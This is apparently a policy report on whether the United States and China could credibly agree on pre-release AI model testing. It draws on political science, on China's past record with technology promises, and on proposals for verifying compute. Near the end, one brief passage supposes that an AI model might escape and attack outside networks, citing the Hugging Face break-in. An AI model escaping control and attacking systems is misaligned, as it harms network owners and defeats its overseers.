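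By Weeks's tests, China under Xi looks more personalist than it did in the 1990s. The party still has its own institutions, and most senior officials rose through its ranks, so China is probably a mixture of personalist and party rule. Weeks counted such mixtures as personalist. If anything, her theory suggests that Xi's greater personal control has made his promises less credible.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how secure Xi's position is. Even if the Politburo could remove him, that would not make foreign governments trust him more unless they knew it. Secrecy about elite politics can therefore make China less credible than a one-party state might otherwise be.

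### Two-level games and veto points

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains both with foreigners and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. Putnam calls the agreements that could win enough domestic support the negotiator's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

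A veto point is any stage at which somebody can block a decision. More veto points usually mean a smaller win-set. The US Senate is a powerful veto point, because 34 of its 100 members can stop a treaty. A small win-set makes agreement harder, but it also helps the side that has it to bargain. During negotiations over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot claim as convincingly that they need approval at home.

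Xi faces fewer veto points than Trump, but an institution can block an agreement without holding a vote. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's army might similarly resist a testing agreement, though Xi could overrule it.

Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep it but cannot get the necessary support at home. For example, American negotiators once promised to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of calculating import duties, but Congress refused to approve the change. According to Putnam, the separation of powers makes involuntary defection more likely and makes foreign governments more cautious about dealing with the United States.

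An agreement can survive domestic division. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control by the end of 1980, although Congress had blocked such a move. West Germany and Japan carried out their side of the bargain more than six months before he acted. Carter could have taken the benefit and done nothing, but in April 1979 he chose to remove the controls gradually, so that prices would reach world levels by October 1981.

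Carter's promise survived partly because some of his own officials had already wanted the policy and could now cite the agreement. A testing agreement would have similar allies in Washington and the states, including the seventeen senators who asked Trump to negotiate one. It would need their support because Trump is reluctant to add guardrails.

### The legal forms of an American promise

A president can promise pre-release testing in several ways. The easiest ones have the least legal force.

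| Form | Approval needed | How a later president could leave | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political statement | The president | Ignore or disown it | None by itself |
| Executive agreement | The president, acting within existing powers | Withdraw, usually without Congress | Only through powers that existing law gives |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Perhaps withdraw alone, but any law passed to carry it out would remain | Binding if Congress writes the duty into law |
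| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of voting senators | In practice, often withdraw alone | Often none until Congress passes a law |

The Lima statement and the September texts are political statements that Congress did not have to approve. This made them quick to produce, but it also leaves the next president free to drop them. President Barack Obama likewise made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

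Senate approval does not guarantee that a promise will last. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union, but Trump accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019 without a vote in Congress. The treaty was still harder to leave quietly than a joint statement, because it required six months' notice and a stated reason.

A treaty also might not bind an AI company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. It also held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to follow an international court's judgment on his own authority. A president who had promised Beijing that companies would test their models might likewise be unable to make a company or a state comply.

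The president does have some powers over AI companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to demand reports from companies training the largest models. Trump's government used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. But neither power creates a general duty to test models before release, and companies could challenge an attempt to use them more broadly. No federal statute requires a private laboratory to follow an understanding with China.

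Congress could make an AI agreement easier to approve by using a procedure it created for trade deals, although a majority would first have to want an agreement. After the failure over import duties, it passed a law in 1974 that gave future trade deals a yes-or-no vote, so that members could not rewrite a deal after foreign governments had signed it.

Democratic leaders often deal with these difficulties by promising less. *Careful Commitments*, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, examines alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and finds that democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise to consult in a future crisis than to promise active military help. It argues that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking their word, so they choose promises they can keep. The AI incident channel is a modest promise of this kind, since it leaves companies free to release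 what they like.

### Successors and subordinates

American policy on AI has already changed with the president. The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump returned to office, and on his first day he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements. His term ends in January 2029. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) point out that frequent elections make leaders accountable but may weaken long-term promises. They look for cases in which a new leader has different domestic supporters, since a successor with the same supporters has less reason to change course.

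Staff can change even under the same president. A Chinese tester seeking a counterpart at CAISI in 2026 would have found Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall soon after, and Arvind Raman as acting director from July. Official and press accounts of these changes differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still in the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. The department told Axios that it had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary.

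In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both men and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). He asked the department to explain each decision. An exchange between testers would be hard to sustain if one side's leadership changed every few months, though none of this shows that Washington would break a promise to China.

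According to ABC News, some critics fear that the centre's new informal reporting line to the White House could lead to political interference, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and prominence. Closer ties might also help it speak for the president in talks with China, but they would make its work depend more on who is president.

The division of power between Washington and the states also limits what Trump can promise Beijing. He cannot promise that California will repeal its AI law, or that every state will copy it. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on enforcing many of them. The same division gives American policy some stability. California's reporting rules will remain in force after Trump leaves office unless legislators or courts remove them, whatever happens to the dialogue.

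Some Chinese observers see an opportunity in working with US states. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney as saying that federal cooperation might be slow, but California could go first, building trust and rules that others could later adopt. California has already signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese ministries. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and a state could not open intelligence files or federal laboratories to China.

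China has had much steadier leadership than the United States. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since November 2012 and has dealt with three American presidents, one of them in two separate terms. If he ordered Chinese developers to test their models, no election would interrupt the policy.

No Chinese institution can make Xi keep his own order. In October 2022 he was still defending his "zero-COVID" policy at a party congress. Less than two months later, after street protests, the government abandoned most of it with little warning or preparation. The reversal was hardly a bad decision in itself, since it freed people from severe restrictions, but it showed that hospitals and foreigners could not rely on Xi's years of firm commitment to predict what the policy would be in a month.

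Xi's attention to a promise made to Washington could fade. He wants China to lead in AI and to keep the technology safe, and officials have to judge which aim matters more to him at any moment. If he stopped mentioning model testing, one provincial regulator might take this as permission to be lenient, while another might keep enforcing the old rule strictly for fear of guessing wrong. Many officials would wait for a clearer signal.

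Xi's eventual departure is a larger uncertainty. He is 73 and has no obvious successor. A new leader might continue his policies because the same party would still be in charge. Yet within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, the party had reversed much of what he stood for. A promise that depended mainly on Xi's personal authority could be especially vulnerable, since officials would no longer have to fear him.

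As long as Xi remains in power and interested, a Chinese order to test models would probably be steadier than an American president's unwritten promise. An act of Congress would be more durable than either, but Congress has not passed one.

### Whether outsiders can tell

American reversals are usually easy to see. Presidents announce that they are leaving agreements, the official record shows when orders are rescinded, and the press reported Burns's removal within days. Reporters and members of Congress then argue in public about the reasons. But the public record has large gaps. A president could quietly stop asking companies for voluntary tests, and Chinese officials might notice only if a company or a former official talked.

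Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, compared Japan and the United States and argued that domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor a government's promises. China is at a clear disadvantage because foreign governments may have to infer a change of policy from speeches, appointments and the absence of familiar names. In March 2026, for example, Liu Guozhi, a former head of the military's science and technology commission, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members, which an Asia Society briefing treats as part of a purge of the armed forces. Public records suggest that local units set up under that commission to track new technology kept working, so even a visible purge did not reveal a change in policy.

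Outsiders also need to know why a promise failed. If an American company refused a test, Trump could blame Congress or the courts, and Chinese officials could check whether the law really prevented him from requiring it. Some would still suspect that the law was an excuse. Putnam warns that a negotiator may present deliberate cheating as an inability to keep a promise.

Xi would find it harder to persuade foreigners that he had been unable to keep a promise. Because Americans think of him as all-powerful, they would probably treat a ministry's delay or a company's disobedience as his decision, sometimes wrongly. China's leaders could reduce this risk by letting outsiders see more of how orders reach companies, but that would mean revealing disagreements the party normally keeps private.

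Bessent has said that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Clear terms would help. Yuyuan Tantian, citing people involved on the Chinese side, listed possible work for the November exchange, including deciding which incidents governments must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to report. An official who missed a deadline would find it harder to claim that the two sides had understood the promise differently, although the deadline would not give either country a way to force the other to comply.

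## China's record of keeping and enforcing promises about technology

China has promised to restrain dangerous technology before, and outsiders know a good deal about how well it kept those promises. In 2015 Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack foreign companies to help its own. China had also joined a treaty to end production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. Unlike these promises to other governments, China's rules against making gene-edited babies and mining cryptocurrency are domestic. They are useful mainly for judging whether Beijing can make scientists, companies and provinces obey.

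| Promise or rule | Who broke it | Who detected the breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking for commercial gain (2015) | Hackers tied to state security, according to Washington | Security companies and US intelligence | Hacking fell, then returned |
| No CFC-11 production (from 2010) | Small secret factories | Measuring stations abroad; campaigners | A crackdown from 2018, and emissions fell |
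| No gene-edited babies (2003) | A university scientist, He Jiankui | A journalist, and He himself | Prison, and a new crime in 2021 |
| No cryptocurrency mining (2021) | Miners and at least one senior local official | Chinese inspectors; data from mining networks | Most mining left, but a large minority stayed |

### Hacking for commercial gain

On 25 September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Ordinary spying on governments and armies could continue. The White House published the promise in a fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), much like the one that announced the AI dialogue eleven years later. The two countries also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking. Senior officials would meet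 twice a year to review how well they handled these requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that Obama, with Xi standing beside him, asked, "Are words followed by action?"

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye gave the first detailed answer in *Redline Drawn* (2016). The report examined 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were on the networks of American organisations. FireEye had recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers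 said that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

However, the fall in hacking began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Xi made the promise. FireEye noticed a further drop just before his visit, and Chinese officials may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye offered several explanations for the decline. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its scattered hacking units under tighter command. He was also punishing officers who used state resources for private ends, which would have included stealing secrets for a company on the side. Meanwhile, Washington had begun to respond more forcefully. On 19 May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against any foreign state's personnel, and the decline started within weeks. By August 2015 newspapers were reporting that Obama was preparing economic sanctions. Kevin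 Mandia, who ran FireEye, partly credited the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*.

These explanations are compatible. Xi may have promised Obama something he already wanted for his own reasons, and the threat of sanctions may have made him willing to promise it in public. If so, the 2015 promise looks a lot like the parallel steps that Sheehan recommends for AI.

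FireEye's figures are also limited because the company could see mainly its own customers' networks, and more careful hackers would have been harder to count. It also could not always tell why a group had broken in. Some intruders sought navigation technology that either a Chinese airline supplier or the Chinese air force could have used, and only theft for the supplier would have broken the promise. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the summit. In June 2016 an Obama administration official told reporters that the US government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

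FireEye also found no sign that the groups had all changed their methods at the same time, as they might have after a single order from China's leaders. It doubted that the Chinese government directed them all to the same degree, since they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Xi could therefore have been sincere and still failed to stop some of them, or he could have let some continue and blamed criminals.

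The American government later concluded that China had broken the promise. In March 2018 the US trade representative reported that Chinese hacking of American companies for commercial secrets had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December American prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies and their customers in at least a dozen countries, in association with a bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. Britain, Australia and other allies also criticized China, which denied the accusations.

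No court has tested the charges, because the two men never stood trial in the United States. The Trump administration also had a reason to stress Chinese bad faith, because it was using the trade representative's findings to justify tariffs. But security companies had also reported a revival in hacking, and the allies had no tariffs to justify. Most likely, commercial hacking fell for two or three years, then grew again as state security hackers took over from the army and relations with Washington deteriorated.

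The arrangements that the two presidents set up did not preserve the agreement. The senior officials met three times before Obama left office. Trump's government replaced their meetings with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

American agencies and companies detected the breach in enough detail to name individuals, but this did not bring China back into compliance. That may be partly because Washington had little left to offer or threaten over hacking alone. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by restraining its hackers. By late 2018 it faced tariffs over many other complaints as well, so stopping the hackers would not have lifted the tariffs.

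### A banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that China joined in 1991, required every country to stop producing it by 2010. China told the treaty's secretariat that it had stopped.

American government scientists and their colleagues found the first sign that someone was cheating. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but without new production the leaks should shrink and the decline should speed up. The scientists calculated that the world was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year more than before, an increase of 25 per cent. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of this increase.

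The scientists had two clues to the source of the CFC-11. The difference in its concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the gas was coming from the north. And at an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial chemicals that drift over from eastern Asia.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues located much of the source in eastern China. They measured polluted air from the mainland at stations in Gosan, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, and used wind models to trace it back to its origin. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), eastern China was emitting 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, give or take 3,000. That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most of it came from the provinces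 of Shandong and Hebei.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, had meanwhile contacted 25 Chinese foam manufacturers and suppliers for its 2018 report *Blowing It*. Of the 21 that answered, 18 admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Staff at a factory in Hebei said they received warnings before central government inspections and hid the materials.

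Some Chinese officials knew about the illegal CFC-11 trade before 2018, but China did not enforce its ban hard enough to stop it. In 2015 investigators in Shandong found that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of the gas in less than a year, Caixin reported. In 2017 a Shandong environmental official wrote in a Chinese trade journal that many local firms were buying or using CFC-11 because it was cheap and they ran little risk of punishment. China uncovered 14 CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018 but seized and destroyed only 84 tonnes, according to China Daily.

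After the first scientific paper appeared in May 2018, the environment ministry acted quickly. China described the campaign to the other treaty members in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which UNEP circulated. In July 2018 officials dismantled two secret factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning. From August to October they inspected 1,172 companies. The following summer they inspected another 656, tested products at 322 of them and sent samples from 37 for a second test. From June 2019 the ministry also kept inspectors every day at all 16 Chinese plants that produced the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, as a by-product. Companies offered informants up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000).

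At the same time, the ministry disputed the foreign scientists' figures, though it had invited them to a seminar in China to discuss their work. Its spokesman said in May 2019 that earlier investigations had found no large-scale use of CFC-11. Hu Jianxin of Peking University argued that emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year implied illegal use of tens of thousands of tonnes, more than the foam market could plausibly absorb. This was a serious objection, but later measurements were evidence against it. Emissions of two other chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had risen and fallen in eastern China at about the same time as emissions of CFC-11 itself.

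The same stations then recorded the improvement. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021).

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–17 (2014–18 for the world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the global fall, though the uncertainty is large. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because too few stations cover other regions.

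It is harder to say which measures worked. The 2018 inspections led to fines on six companies, totalling 1.4 million yuan, and the factory raids found tens of tonnes of gas while thousands were escaping every year. Fear of punishment and scarcer raw materials probably did more than the seizures. The timing slightly weakens the view that foreign scientists forced Beijing to act. NOAA reports that illegal production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018, so part of the fall may have come before the paper. The ministry had also stressed strict controls in a January 2018 document, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. But the nationwide campaign followed the paper, and China's environment minister later linked the two, according to China's State Council.

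Chinese scientists now publish measurements of this kind. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from three stations inside the country to estimate that emissions of a related banned gas fell by 72 per cent between 2016 and 2024. This is good evidence that China has kept its promise on the older chemicals, and it comes partly from the kind of data that China once left its neighbours to collect.

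### A vaguer promise about another gas

China's record is worse on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment to the same treaty, which China accepted in 2021, requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". China had already adopted its own programme, and reported that the share of HFC-23 its plants destroyed or otherwise kept out of the air had risen from 45 per cent in 2015 to 99.8 per cent in 2018.

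Measurements at the Korean station at Gosan show nothing close to that improvement. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimated that eastern China released an average of 5,100 tonnes a year from 2021 to 2023, only slightly less than in 2015. For 2023 alone, the treaty's scientific advisers put the figure at about 5,600 tonnes, whereas China reported 900 for the whole country (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025, *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*). Other industrial processes also release some HFC-23, but as far as is known, far too little to explain the gap.

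If the figures are false, nobody outside China knows who is responsible. A factory could switch off its incinerator to save money and still report that it was running. Provincial officials could accept the report without checking, or Beijing could know and choose not to pursue it. Other countries' numbers also look too low. The scientific advisers found smaller gaps in South Korea, western Japan and north-western Europe, and they have no independent estimates for Russia or India.

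The treaty's weak wording makes enforcement harder. The head of its secretariat told Inside Climate News that neither the treaty nor its members had defined "to the extent practicable" or set targets for HFC-23 (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*). In September 2026 a Chinese vice minister said that China had done more than the Kigali Amendment required (Xinhua, *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify*, 2026). He gave figures for the production and use of HFCs as a whole, but none for HFC-23.

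The same station at Gosan detected both the CFC-11 and the HFC-23 emissions. Making any CFC-11 for foam was plainly illegal, and the offenders were small workshops that officials in Beijing had little reason to protect, whereas HFC-23 comes from large, legal chemical companies whose duty is undefined. HFC-23 emissions from eastern China fell by about 30 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but despite years of published measurements, China has not launched a campaign like the one against CFC-11 in 2018.

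China's AI developers are much more like the large chemical companies than the secret foam workshops. If the developers promised to test models "as far as practicable", foreigners could argue for years about whether the developers had kept that promise.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of two embryos to make the resulting twin girls resistant to HIV. They were the world's first known gene-edited babies. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment as reckless, partly because the editing could cause unintended changes that the girls might pass on to their children.

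In 2003 China's health ministry had already banned fertility clinics from altering the genes of human embryos for reproduction, and separate research guidelines banned implanting embryos used in experiments. But the rules carried no criminal penalty of their own, and enforcement depended largely on hospital ethics committees. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences also co-hosted an international meeting in Washington, whose organisers said in a non-binding statement that altering embryos for reproduction would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

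According to Chinese investigators, He Jiankui forged the ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. There is no good evidence that the national leadership knew. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello told He that he disapproved but did not alert the authorities. The news came out on 25 November because a journalist at MIT Technology Review found He's documents in an online Chinese register of clinical trials. By then, He Jiankui had prepared videos to announce the births himself.

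Within days, China's science ministry ordered He to stop, and Guangdong province opened an investigation. The university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court tried him in private, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Prosecutors had to charge all three with practising medicine illegally, because no law made it a crime to edit a baby's genes.

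The legislature filled that gap with a specific criminal law in December 2020, about two years after the scandal. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can face up to seven years in prison if the circumstances are serious enough.

He Jiankui's case is the most encouraging of the four about China's ability to respond, but it was also the easiest to respond to. The experiment embarrassed the country, brought the state no military or commercial advantage, and had one obvious culprit. He Jiankui also publicized what he had done in a video, whereas an AI company would not publicize that it had skipped a safety test.

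The case is less encouraging about prevention. A determined scientist at a well-known public university broke the rules without his supervisors stopping him, and no one in the Chinese hospital system or in American science, despite its openness, raised the alarm in time. China's AI rules have a similar weakness, since no law clearly punishes a developer for failing to look for dangerous abilities.

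### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is physically more like AI than any of the other cases. Miners run warehouses of specialised chips day and night, competing to solve mathematical puzzles that earn them new coins such as bitcoin. In September 2019 about three-quarters of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance.

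Beijing's early attempts to discourage cryptocurrency mining achieved little. In January 2018 a central office for financial risk asked local governments to guide miners towards an "orderly exit". In April 2019 the planning commission proposed listing mining among industries to eliminate, but it removed the item before publishing the final list that autumn. Provinces with surplus electricity had good reason to keep selling it to miners.

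The position changed on 21 May 2021, when a financial committee chaired by Vice Premier Liu He called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. By then mining conflicted with the leadership's priorities, because it helped people move money out of the country, encouraged speculation, and used enough electricity to make Xi's climate targets harder to meet. Inner Mongolia had already announced a ban after missing its energy targets. Within weeks Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan also acted against miners, and Sichuan gave 26 mining projects two days to close. In September the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal, and the planning commission and other agencies ordered an end to mining nationwide.

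Outsiders could confirm that the closures were real, because a false Chinese announcement could not have reduced the bitcoin network's total computing power. Anyone can estimate that total from how quickly the network solves the puzzles, and it fell by about half between May and early July.

Cambridge also estimated where the remaining miners were, using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards.

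| Month | China's share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | about 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | about 22% |
| January 2022 | about 21% |

China's recorded share of the world's mining rose from zero in August to a fifth a month later. The Cambridge researchers thought secret miners had probably kept working through the summer, disguising their location with foreign internet addresses, and had then grown less careful. The pools that supplied the data represented only about a third of the world's mining, so the percentages are rough. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, still put China's share at about 14 per cent in October 2025.

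Local officials helped some miners hide. As party chief of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, Xiao Yi gave a mining company subsidies and electricity and told departments to falsify power statistics to conceal the mining. The party expelled him in November 2021. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power. The abuse of power charge included the mining scheme.

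The ban was a large but incomplete success. It removed more than half of China's share of a profitable industry in a few months, which few democratic governments could have done so quickly. But a good deal of mining continued, even though the order was the strongest possible and miners' electricity bills should have revealed them. Four years later, miners with cheap power in remote provinces still thought the risk was worth taking.

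### When exposure led to enforcement

Foreign scientists reported the illegal CFC-11 emissions before Beijing began its national campaign against them, and a foreign magazine revealed He Jiankui's gene-editing work before prosecutors charged him. In both cases the leadership had little to lose by enforcing the rule and could repair some of the damage to its reputation. Exposure had much less effect when compliance meant giving up more. Washington accused named hackers of working for Chinese state security, and Beijing denied it. Scientists have reported the gap between China's stated and measured HFC-23 emissions for years, and the response has been slow. Chinese leaders acted against cryptocurrency miners without foreign exposure because they already wanted them gone.

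These four cases cast doubt on two common claims, though they cannot establish a rule and each has other possible explanations. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI treaty with Beijing, expect party members to make sure that Chinese companies ignore one. China's enforcement against CFC-11 does not fit that prediction, since officials closed factories and monitored suppliers to restore compliance with an international treaty. But foam makers evaded the state for years, and miners still do, so Xi's authority does not guarantee that everyone covered by an order will obey it.

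Inspectors might find a testing promise easier to enforce than the ban on CFC-11 because there are so few leading AI developers to watch. The harder problem is whether Beijing would want to enforce it strictly. Xi has reason to fear a runaway model, but AI is central to his plans for the economy and the army, unlike the foam insulation made with CFC-11. If a test delayed an important model while an American rival was pulling ahead, officials would be under pressure to accept a weak test or postpone it. None of the four cases shows Beijing holding back a technology it badly wanted because of a promise to a foreign government, though the hacking pledge came closest and held for a few years.

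### Why a training run is harder to detect than a gas

The Korean and Japanese stations could detect illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades. Scientists could measure total emissions without China's permission and without locating any factories, so their measurements included gas from hidden workshops.

An AI training run produces no such trace. It uses a lot of electricity and many chips whether or not the company tests its models properly, and skipping a test releases nothing into the air. Bitcoin miners revealed themselves because they had to connect to a worldwide network to earn money, but an AI developer can train and test a model without contacting anyone outside its own data centre.

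Delay is a further difficulty. CFC-11 emissions rose from about 2013, scientists reported the rise in 2018, and a fall was clear by 2019. The six-year delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, and NOAA expects the lasting damage to be small. An AI company may replace a model within months, so evidence that it had skipped a test six years earlier would have little practical use.

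As the Hugging Face break-in showed, outsiders are more likely to notice a model attacking their networks than to notice that a test was not done. FireEye's investigators tracked Chinese hackers by the traces left in such networks, and might track a Chinese model the same way. Washington might not know whether someone had ordered the attack or the model had escaped, but it could ask Beijing about a specific incident.

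## Whether verification and incident alerts can replace openness

American investigators would need a person or a device inside a Chinese company to find out whether it had tested a model before release. Researchers have proposed devices that could confirm a test while revealing very little else, and the incident channel could carry warnings without inspection. If either worked, China could cooperate on AI safety and stay closed in most other respects.

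### How much access is too much

An inspector looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where a base is badly defended, so even a government that is not cheating can have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Their mathematical model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the chance that the monitor catches cheating in a given period. Two limits then matter:

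- τ_min is the lowest chance of detection at which cheating no longer pays.
- τ_max is the highest chance of detection that inspections can reach before they reveal too much. Beyond it, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

If spies and satellites alone reach τ_min, the two states need no inspections. Otherwise they can agree only if τ_min ≤ τ_max.

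As a simplified example of the testing promise, with invented numbers, suppose Beijing would gain 3 points by secretly letting a company skip a test, and would lose 2 points if Washington found out. Beijing no longer benefits from cheating when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain, or 2τ ≥ 3(1 − τ). The minimum is therefore τ_min = 0.6, which means inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a skipped test.

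Suppose also that the agreement is worth 4 points to Washington, and that every 10 percentage points of detection require access that exposes Chinese secrets worth half a point. At 80 per cent detection, the exposed secrets are worth 4 points, as much as the agreement, so τ_max = 0.8. Any inspection system that catches between 60 and 80 per cent of skipped tests would suit both governments.

If the same data centre also works for the Chinese army, and every 10 points of detection expose secrets worth a full point, τ_max falls to 0.4. That is below the 0.6 Washington needs, so no agreement is possible, even though the test is the same and Beijing is no more tempted to cheat than before.

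Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many periods and accounts for how quickly cheating would succeed. They also assume that a monitor may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Ruling out false alarms is optimistic for AI, where an inspector could easily mistake an unusual test for a missing one.

One of their results is that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however little they trusted each other. This contradicts a common argument of the sceptics.

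Coe and Vaynman also find that inspections are more dangerous for a state that controls the press and whose army owns the inspected sites than for a state with a free press, where civilian firms own them. The closed state has more to hide in the same buildings. China's leading AI developers are mostly companies rather than army units, so China falls somewhere between the two. American laboratories also have secrets worth stealing, including the weights of their best models.

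Historical cases partly support the theory. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Many in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. But Britain, a democracy with a free press, also resisted inspections between the world wars, because it feared revealing its military weaknesses. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside.

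### Six ways to check a data centre

In the army data centre example, the two governments could save the agreement by changing the inspection method. A device that reported only whether a test had taken place might expose secrets worth 0.4 points for every 10 points of detection, a rate at which even perfect detection would be safe.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how engineers might build such devices. It lists four things an inspector must establish: that a company produced its models in the way it claims, that its test results are genuine, that all the work done in its known data centres is accounted for, and that it has no hidden data centres. The proposals cover only operations that run thousands of AI chips for months.

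They then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The table adds whether each would need China's consent if the Americans were checking a Chinese company.

| Layer | How it would work | Chinese consent | Ready to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Needed | Simple versions only |
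| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined read data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needed | No |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure how much work the chips do, and secure computers repeat samples of it | Needed | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately to a designated body | Needed to protect staff | Yes, but may not work well |
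| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Needed | Yes, but may not work well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Not needed | Already in use |

The chip features, taps and sensors would widen the range of possible agreements most. They could analyse a company's code and data on site and send out only the conclusion. But Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. For example, nobody can yet use the traffic between chips to reliably confirm that a data centre ran only the declared work.

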